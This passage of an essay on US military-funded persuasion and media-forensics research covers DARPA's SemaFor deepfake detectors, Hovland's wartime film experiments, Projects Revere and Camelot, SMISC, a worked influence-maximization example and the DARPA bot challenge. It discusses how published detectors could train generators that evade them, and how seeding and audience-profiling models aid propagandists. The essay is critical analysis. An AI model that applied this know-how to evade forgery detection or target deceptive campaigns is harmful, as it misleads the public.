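SemaFor, which ran from 2020 to September 2024, grew out of doubts about using digital traces to detect forgeries. *What is Semantic Forensics?*, on the program's website, says that forgers can often fool detectors of statistical fingerprints "with minimal additional resources". ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for Semantic Media Detection Concepts* (2019) reported that DARPA would not accept proposals that relied on sensor noise or fingerprints.

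DARPA looked instead for mistakes in meaning. Its notice to bidders, *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, gives the example of a computer-generated face with mismatched earrings. A forger would have to get every such detail right, because the defender would need to find only one or a few errors.

Turek (2019), a briefing also titled *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, explains the three tasks with an invented news story. Bob Smith of NewsWire reports that a "vast, violent group" gathered at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest cuts to Social Security. But in the accompanying recording, a speaker welcomes people to a beautiful spring day and the crowd cheers.

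To detect the forgery, software extracts the people, places and events from the text, pictures and sound, matches them up and looks for contradictions. The material is consistent in showing a protest, but not in showing that it was rainy or violent. Attribution means checking whether the story came from Smith and NewsWire. The evidence against this is that Smith covers technology, the vocabulary is not his, and NewsWire uses pictures differently. Characterization means judging whether someone falsified the story with malicious intent. The evidence for malice is the unsupported word "violent" and the false credit to a trusted news agency.

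A contradiction in a news story may be an honest error or have an innocent explanation. A technology reporter may have covered a protest for a sick colleague, or rain may have started after the speeches. Software can find the contradiction, but inferring malice requires more evidence. SemaFor's plan for inferring malice included models of how polarizing a story was and how likely it was to go viral. Although the program was defensive, a propagandist could use such models to choose among drafts.

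The targets became stricter over three phases. Detectors were supposed to catch 80% of forgeries with 10% false alarms in the first 18 months, 85% with 8% in the next 18, and 90% with 5% in the last 12. The baseline was that people caught 60% of deepfakes. DARPA told bidders in *FAQ SemaFor* (2019) that the program would concentrate on English, which left out much of the propaganda that its likely users would meet abroad.

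Some deceptive pictures are genuine images with false captions or locations. Sabir, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020) studied these in *MEG*. Their software retrieved several related items from a reference collection and compared them with the suspect picture and its caption. It made up to 25% fewer errors than earlier methods. Such a system can recognize an old photograph from another war only if it can find the original, or something close to it, in its collection.

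*Twitter-COMMs* (2021) addressed the same problem in posts about climate, COVID and military vehicles. Its training data included both random mismatches of image and text and harder ones, which matter because a propagandist would choose a picture that seems to fit the story. SemaFor supplied human-curated test cases, including 1,368 news items, 256 of them false.

### Machine-written text

Text has no sensor pattern or shadows to check. One early method, which Turek showed to bidders, used a language model to measure how predictable each word was, because AI systems chose more predictable words than people did. But people also write predictably, especially in forms and official letters.

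*Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) instead compares an article with its pictures. One of its examples is a machine-written war report in which a bomber strikes an "Afghan Afghan Army vehicle". Current language models rarely make such mistakes, so looking for them is no longer a good way to detect machine-written text.

Developers can also have a generator add a hidden watermark to its output. Christodorescu and colleagues note that paraphrasing removes the simpler text watermarks and that ordinary compression removes some image watermarks. Watermarks help only if the forger uses a generator that adds them.

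### How detectors fare against newer generators

The most encouraging SemaFor result involves StyleGAN3, an image generator from the chip company NVIDIA. SemaFor teams tested their detectors on its images before its release, with no examples to train on and no knowledge of its design, yet Christodorescu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.99. NVIDIA held the generator back until the detectors were ready, and both became public on the same day.

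This result shows that a detector can work on an unfamiliar generator. But StyleGAN3 was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type researchers already knew well, and many newer generators work differently. The result also does not show how well the detectors would work against someone trying to evade them.

SemaFor ended in September 2024, so its evaluations could not cover the generators of 2025 and 2026. In its fiscal year 2025 budget request, quoted by Biometric Update, DARPA called purely statistical detection "now insufficient". An executive at Aptima, which DARPA hired to find markets for the tools, said in 2025 that forgery technology was moving faster than traditional forensics. Both had an interest in the next generation of tools, and neither gave an error rate. Their statements are evidence that detectors need constant updating. The StyleGAN3 score and the MediFor percentages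 are not estimates of how well any detector works today.

DARPA has tried to keep the testing going. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) announced AI FORCE, a public competition to distinguish generated images from authentic ones, and an open-source catalog of SemaFor tools. The research institute that took over SemaFor's detection work now runs the competition. NIST opened its own tests to teams worldwide after MediFor, but its *Open Media Forensics Challenge* now lists that evaluation as finished.

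Some tools have gone to government agencies, and DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day Presentation* (2024) mentions workshops on commercial uses with a major news outlet and a company that works with Hollywood. Building detectors requires a supply of new fakes. *ROTC students are helping the military defend against AI deepfakes* (Seck, 2025) describes a Syracuse University laboratory that has made a false CNN story about drone sightings and a picture of a bomb blast in Kyiv. The laboratory's work began with an $830,958 DARPA subcontract in 2020.

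### Why a detector can help a forger

A GAN consists of two programs that train against each other. One makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. The first program uses the second's judgments to make its next images more convincing. Researchers have used the same arrangement in forensics. *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency* (2020) describes an earlier system that trained a "bad actor" to falsify the information attached to pictures and a "watchdog" to detect the falsifications.

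Anyone who can run a published detector can see which forgeries it misses, and a developer can in principle use its scores to train a generator that evades it. This could help a foreign propagandist, or Special Operations Command, which has sought deepfake tools. Detectors that check meaning, such as whether text matches an image, are also vulnerable. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency* lists generators that learn to match text with images as a subject for future research.

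MediFor's last evaluation gives some evidence that deliberate evasion works. Among blurred images, detectors did best when the editor had only applied the blur and worst when the editor had also tampered with the sensor pattern and the traces of the camera model.

DARPA wanted a suite of detectors because a forgery that gets past one may still be caught by another. But adding detectors also adds false alarms. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine images, a genuine image has a 64% chance of being flagged by at least one. MediFor's prototypes merged the results into a single integrity score, according to GovCIO's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*.

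Keeping detectors secret in response would prevent outsiders from checking their mistakes, which the MediFor results show can be large. A newspaper accused of printing a fake could not examine the method behind the accusation. Small newsrooms and election offices, which can't build their own detectors, would have none to use.

A trusted laboratory could measure a confidential detector's error rate without giving the public access to it. MediFor's later rounds worked in much the same way, with teams delivering packaged software for a contractor to run. The StyleGAN3 release was another compromise, since the public got the detectors at the same time as the generator. It depended on a cooperative company, though, and a hostile intelligence service will not hold back a generator until detectors are ready.

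Evading detection is technically possible, but the evidence doesn't show that forgers have gained much from DARPA's open catalog. The argument for publishing detection tools is strongest for those that compare a story with outside facts. To get past a good tool of this kind, a forger would have to make the story agree with weather records, the original photographs and other reports of the event, which limits the lies the forger can tell.

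## Persuasion experiments paid for by the military, 1942 to 1970

Detecting a forged message does not show whether it changed anyone's mind. The US Army began persuasion experiments soon after Pearl Harbor, with its own recruits as the first subjects.

General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for films to explain the war to new soldiers. Capra made seven, each about 50 minutes long, under the title *Why We Fight*. Marshall's office wanted them to build belief in the cause, confidence in the Allies and resentment of the enemy. Carl Hovland and other psychologists in the War Department's Research Branch had to find out whether the films had these effects. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

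### What the films changed

The researchers tested one film, *The Battle of Britain*, on 4,200 men. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), the researchers paired companies of similar age, regional origin and test scores, then showed the film to half the men. The other half were a control group, so that the researchers would not mistake the effect of war news for the effect of the film. Most of the men answered questions before and after. Another 1,200 answered only afterward, in case answering the first questionnaire affected answers to the second.

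The men did not know that the Army was testing the film. The researchers described the questionnaire as a general opinion survey and padded it with unrelated questions. They printed "REVISED" at the top of the second version to explain why they were asking twice. They did not ask for names, kept officers out of the room, and matched each man's two forms by his handwriting and personal details.

| Answer a week after the film | Control group | Saw the film |
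|---|---|---|
| Knew why German bombers had failed to destroy British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% |
| The bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% |
| The Nazis failed because of determined British resistance | 48% | 70% |
| Unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve at home | 38% | 41% |

A gap of six percentage points was enough to rule out chance. The film taught facts and changed how men interpreted the events it showed, but it did not measurably increase their willingness to fight. It also did little to improve their opinion of the British. The gap was seven points on whether Britain was doing all it could to win. Lowery and De Fleur call that negligible, although it exceeds their own six-point threshold. Tests of three other films in the series gave similar results.

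Hovland's team suspected that newspapers and newsreels had already formed the recruits' attitudes, leaving the films little to add. A man's willingness to fight also depends on his family and his fear of death, which one film is unlikely to outweigh. The results therefore don't rule out that propaganda motivates some people.

The researchers also questioned some men nine weeks after the film. The men had forgotten many of the facts, but some changes of opinion had grown, according to a 1949 summary in Items, the bulletin of the Social Science Research Council. Hovland's team called this growth a sleeper effect. One explanation was that men who at first distrusted the source later remembered the message but forgot where it came from.

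### One side or both sides

In early 1945 the Army worried that its soldiers expected a quick victory over Japan. Hovland's team prepared two radio talks, both concluding that the war would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. One gave only the reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of Japan's army. The other added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority.

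*The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1954) reprints the team's account. Eight platoons heard each talk and eight heard neither, and 625 men answered questions before and after. To calculate a talk's net effect, the researchers took the percentage of men who raised their estimate of the war's length, subtracted the percentage who lowered it, and then subtracted the control group's difference.

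| Group | Net effect, one side | Net effect, both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| High school graduates | 35% | 49% |
| Had not finished high school and expected a long war | 64% | −3% |

On average, the two talks worked equally well. Opposing arguments made the talk more persuasive to men who disagreed at the start and to better educated men, but weakened it for less educated men who already agreed. That last result comes from a small group, probably fewer than 30 men per talk. Still, a propagandist who knew each listener's schooling and opinions could use the table to choose which version to give him.

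Both talks left out the possibility that the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan, because the Army could not take a position on it. Among men who heard the two-sided talk, 23% pointed out the omission, compared with 13% of the others. A speaker who seems to cover both sides apparently loses credibility by leaving out something the audience knows.

Japan surrendered about three months after Germany, so the more persuasive talks left their listeners more mistaken. The talks were not lies, because most military experts believed the forecast of a longer war. But the soldiers had no say in whether the Army should try to change their minds.

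### Project Revere

American forces dropped about three billion leaflets in the Second World War and billions more in Korea, but had little evidence about who read them. Between 1951 and 1953, the Air Force paid sociologists at the University of Washington about a third of a million dollars to study the problem. Stuart Dodd led the work, called Project Revere.

De Fleur, who took part, recalls that the Air Force imposed few restrictions and wanted basic research. But a project paper read at a scientific meeting in Boston in December 1953 gives the Air Force's aim as improving "the leaflet weapon in psychological warfare". Both accounts can be true, because the Air Force let the researchers choose their questions and methods as long as they studied leaflets.

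The team began by dropping 55,000 leaflets on Salt Lake City and 326,000 on Birmingham, Alabama. People seldom passed the messages on by word of mouth, so the researchers offered free coffee as an incentive. In a Washington State town of about 1,000 people, interviewers posing as coffee company representatives taught 17% of households the slogan "Gold Shield Coffee; Good as Gold!" and gave each a pound of coffee. They promised another pound to every household that knew the slogan three days later, and a light plane dropped 30,000 leaflets advertising the offer.

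When the interviewers returned, 84% of the people they spoke to knew a recognizable version of the slogan. But it lost words as it passed from person to person, and some residents recited another brand's slogan. The 84% is also a poor guide to wartime propaganda, because the experiment involved free coffee and propaganda rarely comes with a reward.

The largest experiment compared eight towns. The researchers dropped one leaflet for every four residents on the first, doubled the ratio for each town after that, and reached 32 leaflets per resident in the last. Three days later, 25% of the people interviewed in the first town knew the message, against 88% in the last. With *r* leaflets per resident, the team's fitted curve is approximately:

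percentage who knew the message = 42.9 + 8.8 × log₂ *r*

Each doubling adds about nine percentage points, so going from one leaflet per resident to two gains as much as going from 16 to 32. The formula fails at high ratios, since it predicts 105% at 128 leaflets per resident. The researchers tested each ratio in only one town, so they could not separate the effect of the leaflets from differences between towns. The town with one leaflet for every two residents did better than the town with one per resident, by 37% to 30%.

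Getting people to act on the leaflets was harder than informing them. The leaflets included a postcard to mail back, and the highest return from any town was 24% of its population. A volunteer civil defense group in that town had urged people to reply.

Officials and local news outlets knew about the drops and agreed to keep quiet until they were over. Residents read on the leaflet that they were part of a "scientific test" of how to spread vital information after an enemy bomber raid. This was true but incomplete, because the wording Lowery and De Fleur print mentions neither the Air Force nor foreign audiences. In an earlier trial, the interviewers had called on people as civil defense representatives. The civil defense office had agreed to this and welcomed the data, so it was really involved, even though its name also served as a cover. The coffee visits were harmless and popular, but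 they plainly used disguise to deceive people.

In *Science of Coercion*, Simpson (1994) reports that the Air Force treated its sponsorship as classified and that Dodd's early article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* did not mention it. Later publications did, and the Boston paper was printed with its Air Force contract number. Simpson also argues that the leaflets were themselves propaganda because they spread fear of Soviet bombers. He ties them to the "bomber gap", an exaggerated estimate of Soviet air power, but that scare peaked in the mid-1950s, after the drops. His broader point, that a test message about an air raid can frighten people whatever the researchers want to measure, does not depend on the date.

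### Project Camelot

The Army's Special Operations Research Office (SORO), at American University in Washington, faced objections to its sponsorship years before it became famous. In 1960 Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a professor of comparative religion at McGill University, urged American University to stop using anthropology for military aims. SORO's technical director replied that people could use any anthropological research to manipulate others, and that the work would have happened without military money. American University's *Letter in Protest of SORO* describes the exchange.

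*Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde 2007) describes Project Camelot, which SORO was preparing by early 1965, as a multi-million-dollar study of what sets off violent social change. Its planners hoped to build a model of a society that would show where revolt was likely and how a government might prevent it. A government could use such a model to remove the causes of unrest or to suppress an opposition.

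Camelot ended before anyone could learn whether such a model was possible. In 1965 Hugo Nutini, an Italian-born Chilean anthropologist who worked in the United States, discussed the project with social scientists in Chile. According to one account cited in MDWiki's *Hugo Nutini*, he crudely altered documents to hide the military's involvement. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then in Chile, had the originals and circulated them. TRANSCEND, a peace network that Galtung later founded, credits his disclosures with ending the project.

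The news strained relations between the two countries, and some Chileans accused the researchers of espionage. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Year After Camelot* reports that members of Chile's Chamber of Deputies who investigated the affair demanded that the government examine all study proposals. The Defense Department canceled Project Camelot in July 1965, and a House foreign affairs subcommittee took testimony about the project's goals. In August the Senate cut $1.1 million from the defense budget. UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds* reports Senator Wayne Morse's complaint that neither Chile's government nor the US ambassador had known of the project.

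*Camelot Equaled 'Costalot'* (Chamberlain, 1965), a newspaper column, argued that Chile had little to fear from the study because it would have revealed nothing new about Chile or the other Latin American countries on its list. If so, concealing the study did more damage than the research could have done.

President Johnson responded by barring the government from sponsoring foreign-area research that the secretary of state judged harmful to foreign relations. The State Department created a Foreign Affairs Research Council to review proposals. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which for a year limited Defense Department research money to projects with a direct and apparent military function. These rules gave American diplomats a veto and tied Defense Department funding more openly to military purposes, but the scholars and citizens of the country under study still gained no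 right to know who was paying.

### Did military money shape the field?

Simpson argues more broadly that psychological warfare programs helped turn communication research into a discipline by paying for work that treated communication as a way to dominate an audience. He names at least six major research centers that depended on such money. Federal contracts supplied 99% of revenue at the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center in 1947. Military and propaganda contracts made up about 75% of the budget at Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research in fiscal year 1950–51.

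His review of academic journals from 1945 to 1955 found several dozen medium or large projects with military, intelligence or propaganda funding, and one comparable civilian study, a Department of Agriculture survey of television's effects on dressmakers. The same few people often both advised the government and received its grants. Hovland sat on a Defense Department panel that oversaw research on morale and psychological warfare. The panel's chairman, Charles Dollard, was president of the Carnegie Corporation, which had paid for Hovland's book.

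Simpson concludes more from some of these figures than they support. Michigan's federal money included surveys of economic attitudes for the Federal Reserve and a naval grant to study leadership, which are not obviously psychological warfare. Simpson says in his opening chapter that government money exceeded 75% of the Columbia bureau's budget "for years", but in his detailed account he reports about that share for one year and says commercial work brought in about half the budget from 1941 to 1946. He acknowledges that academic and commercial interests also shaped the field, and that the state usually did not dictate what scientists could say.

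*Science of Coercion* had a mixed reception. Martin (1994) reviewed it favorably in *How ideas are shaped*. Robert McChesney, a media scholar who admires the book, concedes in its 2014 edition that it never became a standard text for graduate students. Histories of the field offer some evidence against its argument. Several of the eleven studies that Lowery and De Fleur chose as milestones came from worries about what films, comics and television did to children. In 1947 Paul Lazarsfeld, who had founded the Columbia bureau, was promoting face-to-face conversation as a way to spread tolerance. Rohde's account of SORO also complicates the idea that the Army simply bought scholars, since many of them wanted to unite military and academic work.

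It is hard to assign credit for the idea that news travels from the media to "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues came upon it by accident while studying the 1940 presidential election, but Simpson shows that government contracts in the Middle East and the Philippines then paid for much of its development. The military and propaganda agencies therefore helped decide where researchers would apply it.

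There is strong evidence that sponsors influenced which topics researchers studied. Few sociologists would have spent three years on airborne leaflets without the Air Force. Evidence that sponsors also influenced findings would be different. For example, military-funded studies might have reported larger effects than independent studies of the same question, or a sponsor might have kept unwelcome results from publication. The published results of these two projects suggest that the sponsors did not influence findings. Hovland told the Army that its films did not motivate soldiers, and the Revere team told the Air Force that word of mouth garbles a message. But outsiders can't know whether the researchers were as candid in their classified reports.

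### Who should have known

The secrets in the three projects were kept from different people. The soldiers Hovland studied did not know they were in an experiment, though his readers knew that the War Department had supplied the data. The townspeople in Project Revere knew about a test but not its military purpose, and early readers of the research did not learn who had paid for it. Project Camelot's sponsor was hidden from the Chilean scholars whose help the project needed.

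Experimenters have a reason to hide a study's purpose, because participants may answer differently if they know what the researchers hope to find. That justifies delaying the explanation but not withholding it permanently, and newspapers near the Revere towns did explain the drops afterward. The same concern is a weaker reason to hide the sponsor from colleagues, who need to know what they are being asked to join.

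Naming a sponsor can warn readers about a hidden interest, but it can also lead them to dismiss sound work. Hovland and Walter Weiss later measured this second effect by giving Yale students identical articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The paper in Schramm reports that students rated the article with the distrusted name as less fair or its conclusion as less justified in 14 of 16 comparisons. If the sleeper effect is real, the warning may also stop influencing readers before the message does.

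## Modelling how messages spread and persuade online

The Project Revere team needed an airplane, hundreds of thousands of leaflets and door-to-door interviewers to learn how far a message had spread. By 2011 people were sharing messages on Twitter and Facebook, and each share left a record that a computer could count. That July DARPA called for proposals to study how messages spread on social media.

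### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011) offered an estimated $42 million for basic research over about three years. DARPA wanted tools to detect and track the spread of ideas and deceptive messages, and to recognize persuasion campaigns across sites. The tools also had to identify a campaign's participants and their intent, and measure its effects. DARPA also wanted "counter messaging of detected adversary influence operations".

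The fourth goal involves replying to messages, whereas the first three involve monitoring them. DARPA listed bots and "automated content generation" among the relevant technologies for this goal. The goal's wording does not require the counter-messages to be true, although DARPA promises "truthful information" on its program page. Neither description rules out posting a true reply under a false name, which would still deceive readers about who wrote it.

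DARPA justified the program with an anecdote. Rumors about where a certain person was had spread on social media, and people began calling for a crowd to storm the place. Officials who happened to be watching put out messages that dispelled the rumors, and the attack never took place. DARPA gave no names or location, so outsiders can't check the story. Still, the reasoning is sound, because a government that relies on luck to notice such threats will probably miss some of them.

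To test the software, DARPA suggested a closed social network of 2,000 to 5,000 people who had agreed to do much of their posting there and to take part in experiments. It also suggested an online role-playing game with tens of thousands of consenting players. A red team would plant influence campaigns in the network or game, and the other teams would use their software to look for them. No single proposal could cover both building the software and testing it.

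Unlike the residents of the Revere towns, these volunteers would have known about the research. But people who know that someone may be planting propaganda are likely to read more suspiciously than usual, and the staff of one company or university would represent a foreign public poorly.

The team running the network had to certify that it had not collected, stored or created personally identifiable information about Americans in violation of privacy law or department policy. DARPA also barred other agencies and outside sources from supplying such data to the program. The certification ruled out only unlawful handling of Americans' data and gave foreigners no equivalent protection, although TNW's *The US military runs studies on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit* (2014) described it as a ban on using personally identifiable information.

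### The 2014 controversy

On 8 July 2014, The Guardian published an investigation of the studies. Readers were already angry about an experiment in which Facebook had altered people's news feeds to see whether their moods would change. Scripps News' *DARPA Funds Wide-Ranging Social Media Analysis, Says Report* repeated the newspaper's figures of $8.9 million to research groups through IBM and $9.6 million to universities.

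Statewatch's *US military studied how to influence Twitter users in Darpa-funded research* quotes the most serious charge, that several studies had involved "messaging unwitting participants" to see how they responded. The Guardian also reported that the project list included a study of how activists in Occupy, an American protest movement, had used Twitter.

DARPA denied any part in the Facebook experiment. Time's *U.S. Military Sends Scouting Party Into the Twitterverse* quotes DARPA's statement that the work it funded had "focused on public Twitter streams visible and accessible to everybody". This is a reasonable answer to a charge of spying, but it doesn't address researchers writing to strangers to record their replies, which is more than reading a public stream. Time's sample of the papers also includes studies of Reddit, Wikipedia and the fundraising site Kickstarter, so not all the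 work was about Twitter.

The Occupy researchers followed the movement's Twitter activity for 15 months. The most vocal participants already had ties to one another and an interest in politics, and they later drifted away from the movement. These findings would not help anyone break up a protest, but the protesters were Americans engaged in lawful politics, and they had good reason to dislike a military agency paying for the study.

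Peter Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, defended the program as transparent academic work. "I would be troubled if we weren't doing this kind of research," he told Time. The record largely supports him on transparency. Rand Waltzman, who created and managed SMISC, recalls in *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program* that it supported no classified work, produced over 200 papers and cost about $50 million. Publication also made the results available to propagandists, and a list of papers cannot show whether military operators ever used them.

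Some of the papers look more useful for persuasion than they are. One team analyzed 45,000 Kickstarter projects and found that the language of the appeals accounted for 58.56% of the variance in whether projects got their money. Wording is therefore a good predictor of success, but this doesn't show that adding the right phrases to a weak appeal will raise money, because people with better products may also write more confidently. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the product, a researcher would have to change only the words, as Hovland did with his radio talks.

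### Choosing whom to tell first

DARPA wanted "network dynamics modeling", among other technologies. A standard tool for this is the independent cascade model, which David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos analyzed in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). They had viral marketing in mind.

The model has an arrow from one person to another if the second sees what the first posts. Each arrow has a probability *p*, the chance that the second person takes up a message from the first. A few people, called seeds, start with the message. In each round, everyone who has just taken it up gets one chance to pass it along each outgoing arrow, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The cascade stops when nobody new takes up the message in a round.

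For a set of seeds *S*, let σ(*S*) be the average number of people who receive the message, including the seeds. Someone who can contact only *k* people wants the *k* seeds that make σ(*S*) largest.

In an example network of six people, Ben and Carla see Ana's posts, and Dev sees both Ben's and Carla's. Each of these four arrows has *p* = 0.5. Finn sees Emma's posts, with *p* = 0.4, and there are no other arrows.

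Suppose Ana is the only seed. She reaches Ben with probability 0.5 and Carla with probability 0.5. The message gets to Dev by way of Ben only if two attempts in a row succeed, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the same is true by way of Carla. Dev misses it if both routes fail, with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so he gets it with probability 0.4375. Therefore:

σ({Ana}) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4375 = 2.4375

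Ben or Carla alone would reach 1.5 people on average, Emma 1.4, and Dev or Finn 1. Ana and Ben are a pair with the highest individual scores, but they may not be the best two seeds, because Ana might reach Ben anyway.

| Seeds | Calculation | Average number reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 2 + 0.5 for Carla + 0.625 for Dev | 3.125 |
| Ben and Carla | 2 + 0.75 for Dev | 2.75 |
| Ana and Emma | 2.4375 + 1.4 | 3.8375 |

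Ana and Emma are the best of the 15 possible pairs, even though Emma alone does worse than Ben. The message reaches an average of 1.5 people if it starts with Ben alone, but adding Ben when Ana already has it raises the average by only 0.6875.

Mathematicians call this diminishing return submodularity, and it makes large networks manageable. With a million users and ten seeds, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ possible sets, far too many to check. A greedy method picks the best single person, then whoever adds the most to that choice, and so on. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved that, apart from small errors in estimating the averages, this method always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result. In the six-person network, it finds the best pair.

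Suppose the message is that a bridge is closed and everyone should take the northern road. Starting with Ana and Emma warns the most people if the message is true, and they are still the right choice if it is a rumor spread by an army that wants to block the northern road with refugees, because σ has no term for whether the message is true. People may share a lively rumor more readily than a dull correction, which would change the probabilities and perhaps the best seeds, but the relief agency and the hostile army would be solving the same problem.

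A defender often has to act after the rumor has started. Suppose it began with Ana, and a fact-checker has time to warn one other person, who will then ignore it. Warning Emma is useless because the rumor cannot reach her. Warning Dev lowers the average number of people who believe the rumor from 2.4375 to 2, and warning Ben or Carla lowers it to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Ben and Carla are therefore the best people to warn, though neither is among the best people to start a rumor with. A censor could misuse the same method to decide whose account to block.

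In practice, the probabilities are hard to estimate. If Ben often posts the same things as Ana a little later, she may be influencing him, or they may support the same football team. The model also counts people who take up a message, which on social media usually means that they shared it. Sharing a message doesn't show that it persuaded them, just as Hovland's soldiers learned a good deal from *The Battle of Britain* but were hardly more willing to fight.

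### Hunting for 39 bots

In February and March 2015, DARPA tested SMISC's detection methods against known answers in a four-week contest. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams looked for influence bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people to shape opinion on a topic.

The bots came from a separate competition in the fall of 2014, where teams used them on Twitter to counter anti-vaccine misinformation. The company Pacific Social had recorded that competition and knew which accounts were automated. It built a simulated Twitter that replayed the activity of 7,038 accounts, with about 4.1 million tweets, partly redacted profiles and weekly snapshots of who followed whom. Thirty-nine of the accounts were pro-vaccination influence bots, but the contestants did not know how many there were. They also had to distinguish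 these from spam bots and bots with other topics or opinions.

The bots were therefore on the side of medical science. Some had first posted anti-vaccination tweets to gain a footing among vaccine opponents, then switched sides. Even if all their later tweets about vaccines were true, the accounts deceived people about who was writing them.

A team gained one point for each bot it identified and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess. A team that found every bot also received one point for each day left in the contest.

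| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University, with Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

The company Sentimetrix won by starting with a few easily spotted bots and using them to find others. Its analysts found four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts. One clue was inconsistency, such as a profile named MaryJones17 with a photograph of a bearded older man. Others were stock photographs, sentences like those of the 1960s chatbot Eliza, and sessions that ran all day without a break.

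Because a programmer usually makes many bots from the same code, these four helped expose others. Sentimetrix looked for accounts that behaved like the known bots or were connected to them, and found 25 more. It then had enough examples to train a classifier, which picked out the last ten.

The University of Southern California made 39 guesses and got all of them right, which is impressive because only one account in 180 was a target. But the contest was easier than real detection in one important way, because the teams learned immediately from a server whether each guess was correct. Analysts at social media companies don't get that information. DARPA also announced when the first two teams had found every bot, so the others could have worked out the total from the published scores. Subrahmanian and colleagues don't know whether any did.

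The penalties were also mild. A wrong guess lost a quarter of a point and a correct one gained a full point, so guessing was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was better than one in five. On a real platform, that policy could silence four people for every bot.

None of the three leading teams found machine learning sufficient by itself, and all six teams relied partly on human judgment. Subrahmanian and colleagues, who include members of the leading teams, believed the methods could also uncover campaigns run by people, but the contest did not test this. Another problem, described in *Its All in a Name* (2018), is that detectors trained on old data tend to miss new kinds of bots. A language model can now give every account its own style, so odd grammar is no longer much of a clue. The pattern of bots following and reposting one another may remain useful for longer, since it does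 not depend on how well they write.

### Stories, simulations and audiences

In 2011, DARPA also opened Narrative Networks, a program that studied how stories affect the brain and body, to help explain why people believe bots. DARPA wanted methods for analyzing stories, measurements of how listeners respond to them, and models of how stories and responses connect in security matters such as political violence.

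The groups DARPA supported included Paul Zak's laboratory at Claremont Graduate University. Volunteers watched a short film about a father whose two-year-old son was dying of cancer, and could then give some of their pay to a related charity. Barraza, Zak and colleagues (2015), in *The heart of the story*, reported that heart and skin measurements taken during the film helped distinguish those who gave from those who did not.

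An advertiser or a propagandist could use such measurements to compare drafts on a test panel. But everyone in the study saw the same film, so the result shows which viewers responded, not whether a different film would have raised more money. Giving a few dollars to a sick child's charity is also very different from abandoning an armed group. Nobody can attach sensors to a foreign population, so an operator would have to assume that the test panel resembled the audience.

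DARPA began SocialSim in 2017 to forecast how information spreads by simulating the people who spread it. Its teams worked on discussions of Syria's White Helmets rescue group and of Venezuela's political crisis, among other subjects. In an early test, they received 30 months of records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had to predict what came next. This meant simulating about 3 million users, who took some 30 million actions on 6 million projects. Evaluators compared the simulated activity with the real activity on many measures.

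Blythe and colleagues, one of the winning teams, described their entry in *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (2019). They tried six kinds of simulated user, and none was the most accurate on every measure. The most successful overall repeated each person's past habits in the same proportions, so someone who had spent most of her time on two projects continued to do so in the simulation.

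This worked because GitHub users change their behavior slowly. The result is useful for forecasting an ordinary month, but discouraging for anyone hoping to simulate a persuasion campaign, which is meant to make people depart from their habits. An accurate forecast of what people will do if left alone is weak evidence of how they would respond to a new message, and testing their response would require sending the message.

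Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) focused on audiences. Analysts already had tools that sorted people by age or sex, but DARPA wanted to group the people who responded to a message by their worldviews, morals and "sacred values", which are commitments people refuse to trade for money or convenience. Researchers in SMISC had earlier done something similar, surveying 799 Reddit users about their values and matching the answers to the words they used.

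INCAS software also had to pick out signs of influence, such as the writer's agenda, concerns and emotions, from messages in several languages. It would then help an analyst link messages across platforms and over time into a single campaign, and estimate how confident to be in the link.

A government that wants its neighbor to close an American base might send posts about national honor to one group and posts about rising rents to another. Each set would look like ordinary local grumbling. An analyst would have reason to suspect a campaign after seeing that the same accounts started both sets and that each set fits the values of the people who received it.

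The analyst's map of the audience would be just as valuable to the government running the campaign. Psychographic groups could reflect many more facts about people than the schooling and opinions that mattered in Hovland's radio experiment, and a language model could write a version of the message for each group. Of SMISC's successors, INCAS therefore has the most obvious offensive use, even though its stated purpose was defensive. How much the government would gain depends on whether messages matched to people's values persuade them better than a good general message, which sorting the audience does not show.

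People with the same grievance often use the same words and share the same articles without anyone directing them. A tool that links messages and wrongly flags this as coordination could lead officials to treat a genuine protest as a foreign plot.

### The Mississippi narrative center

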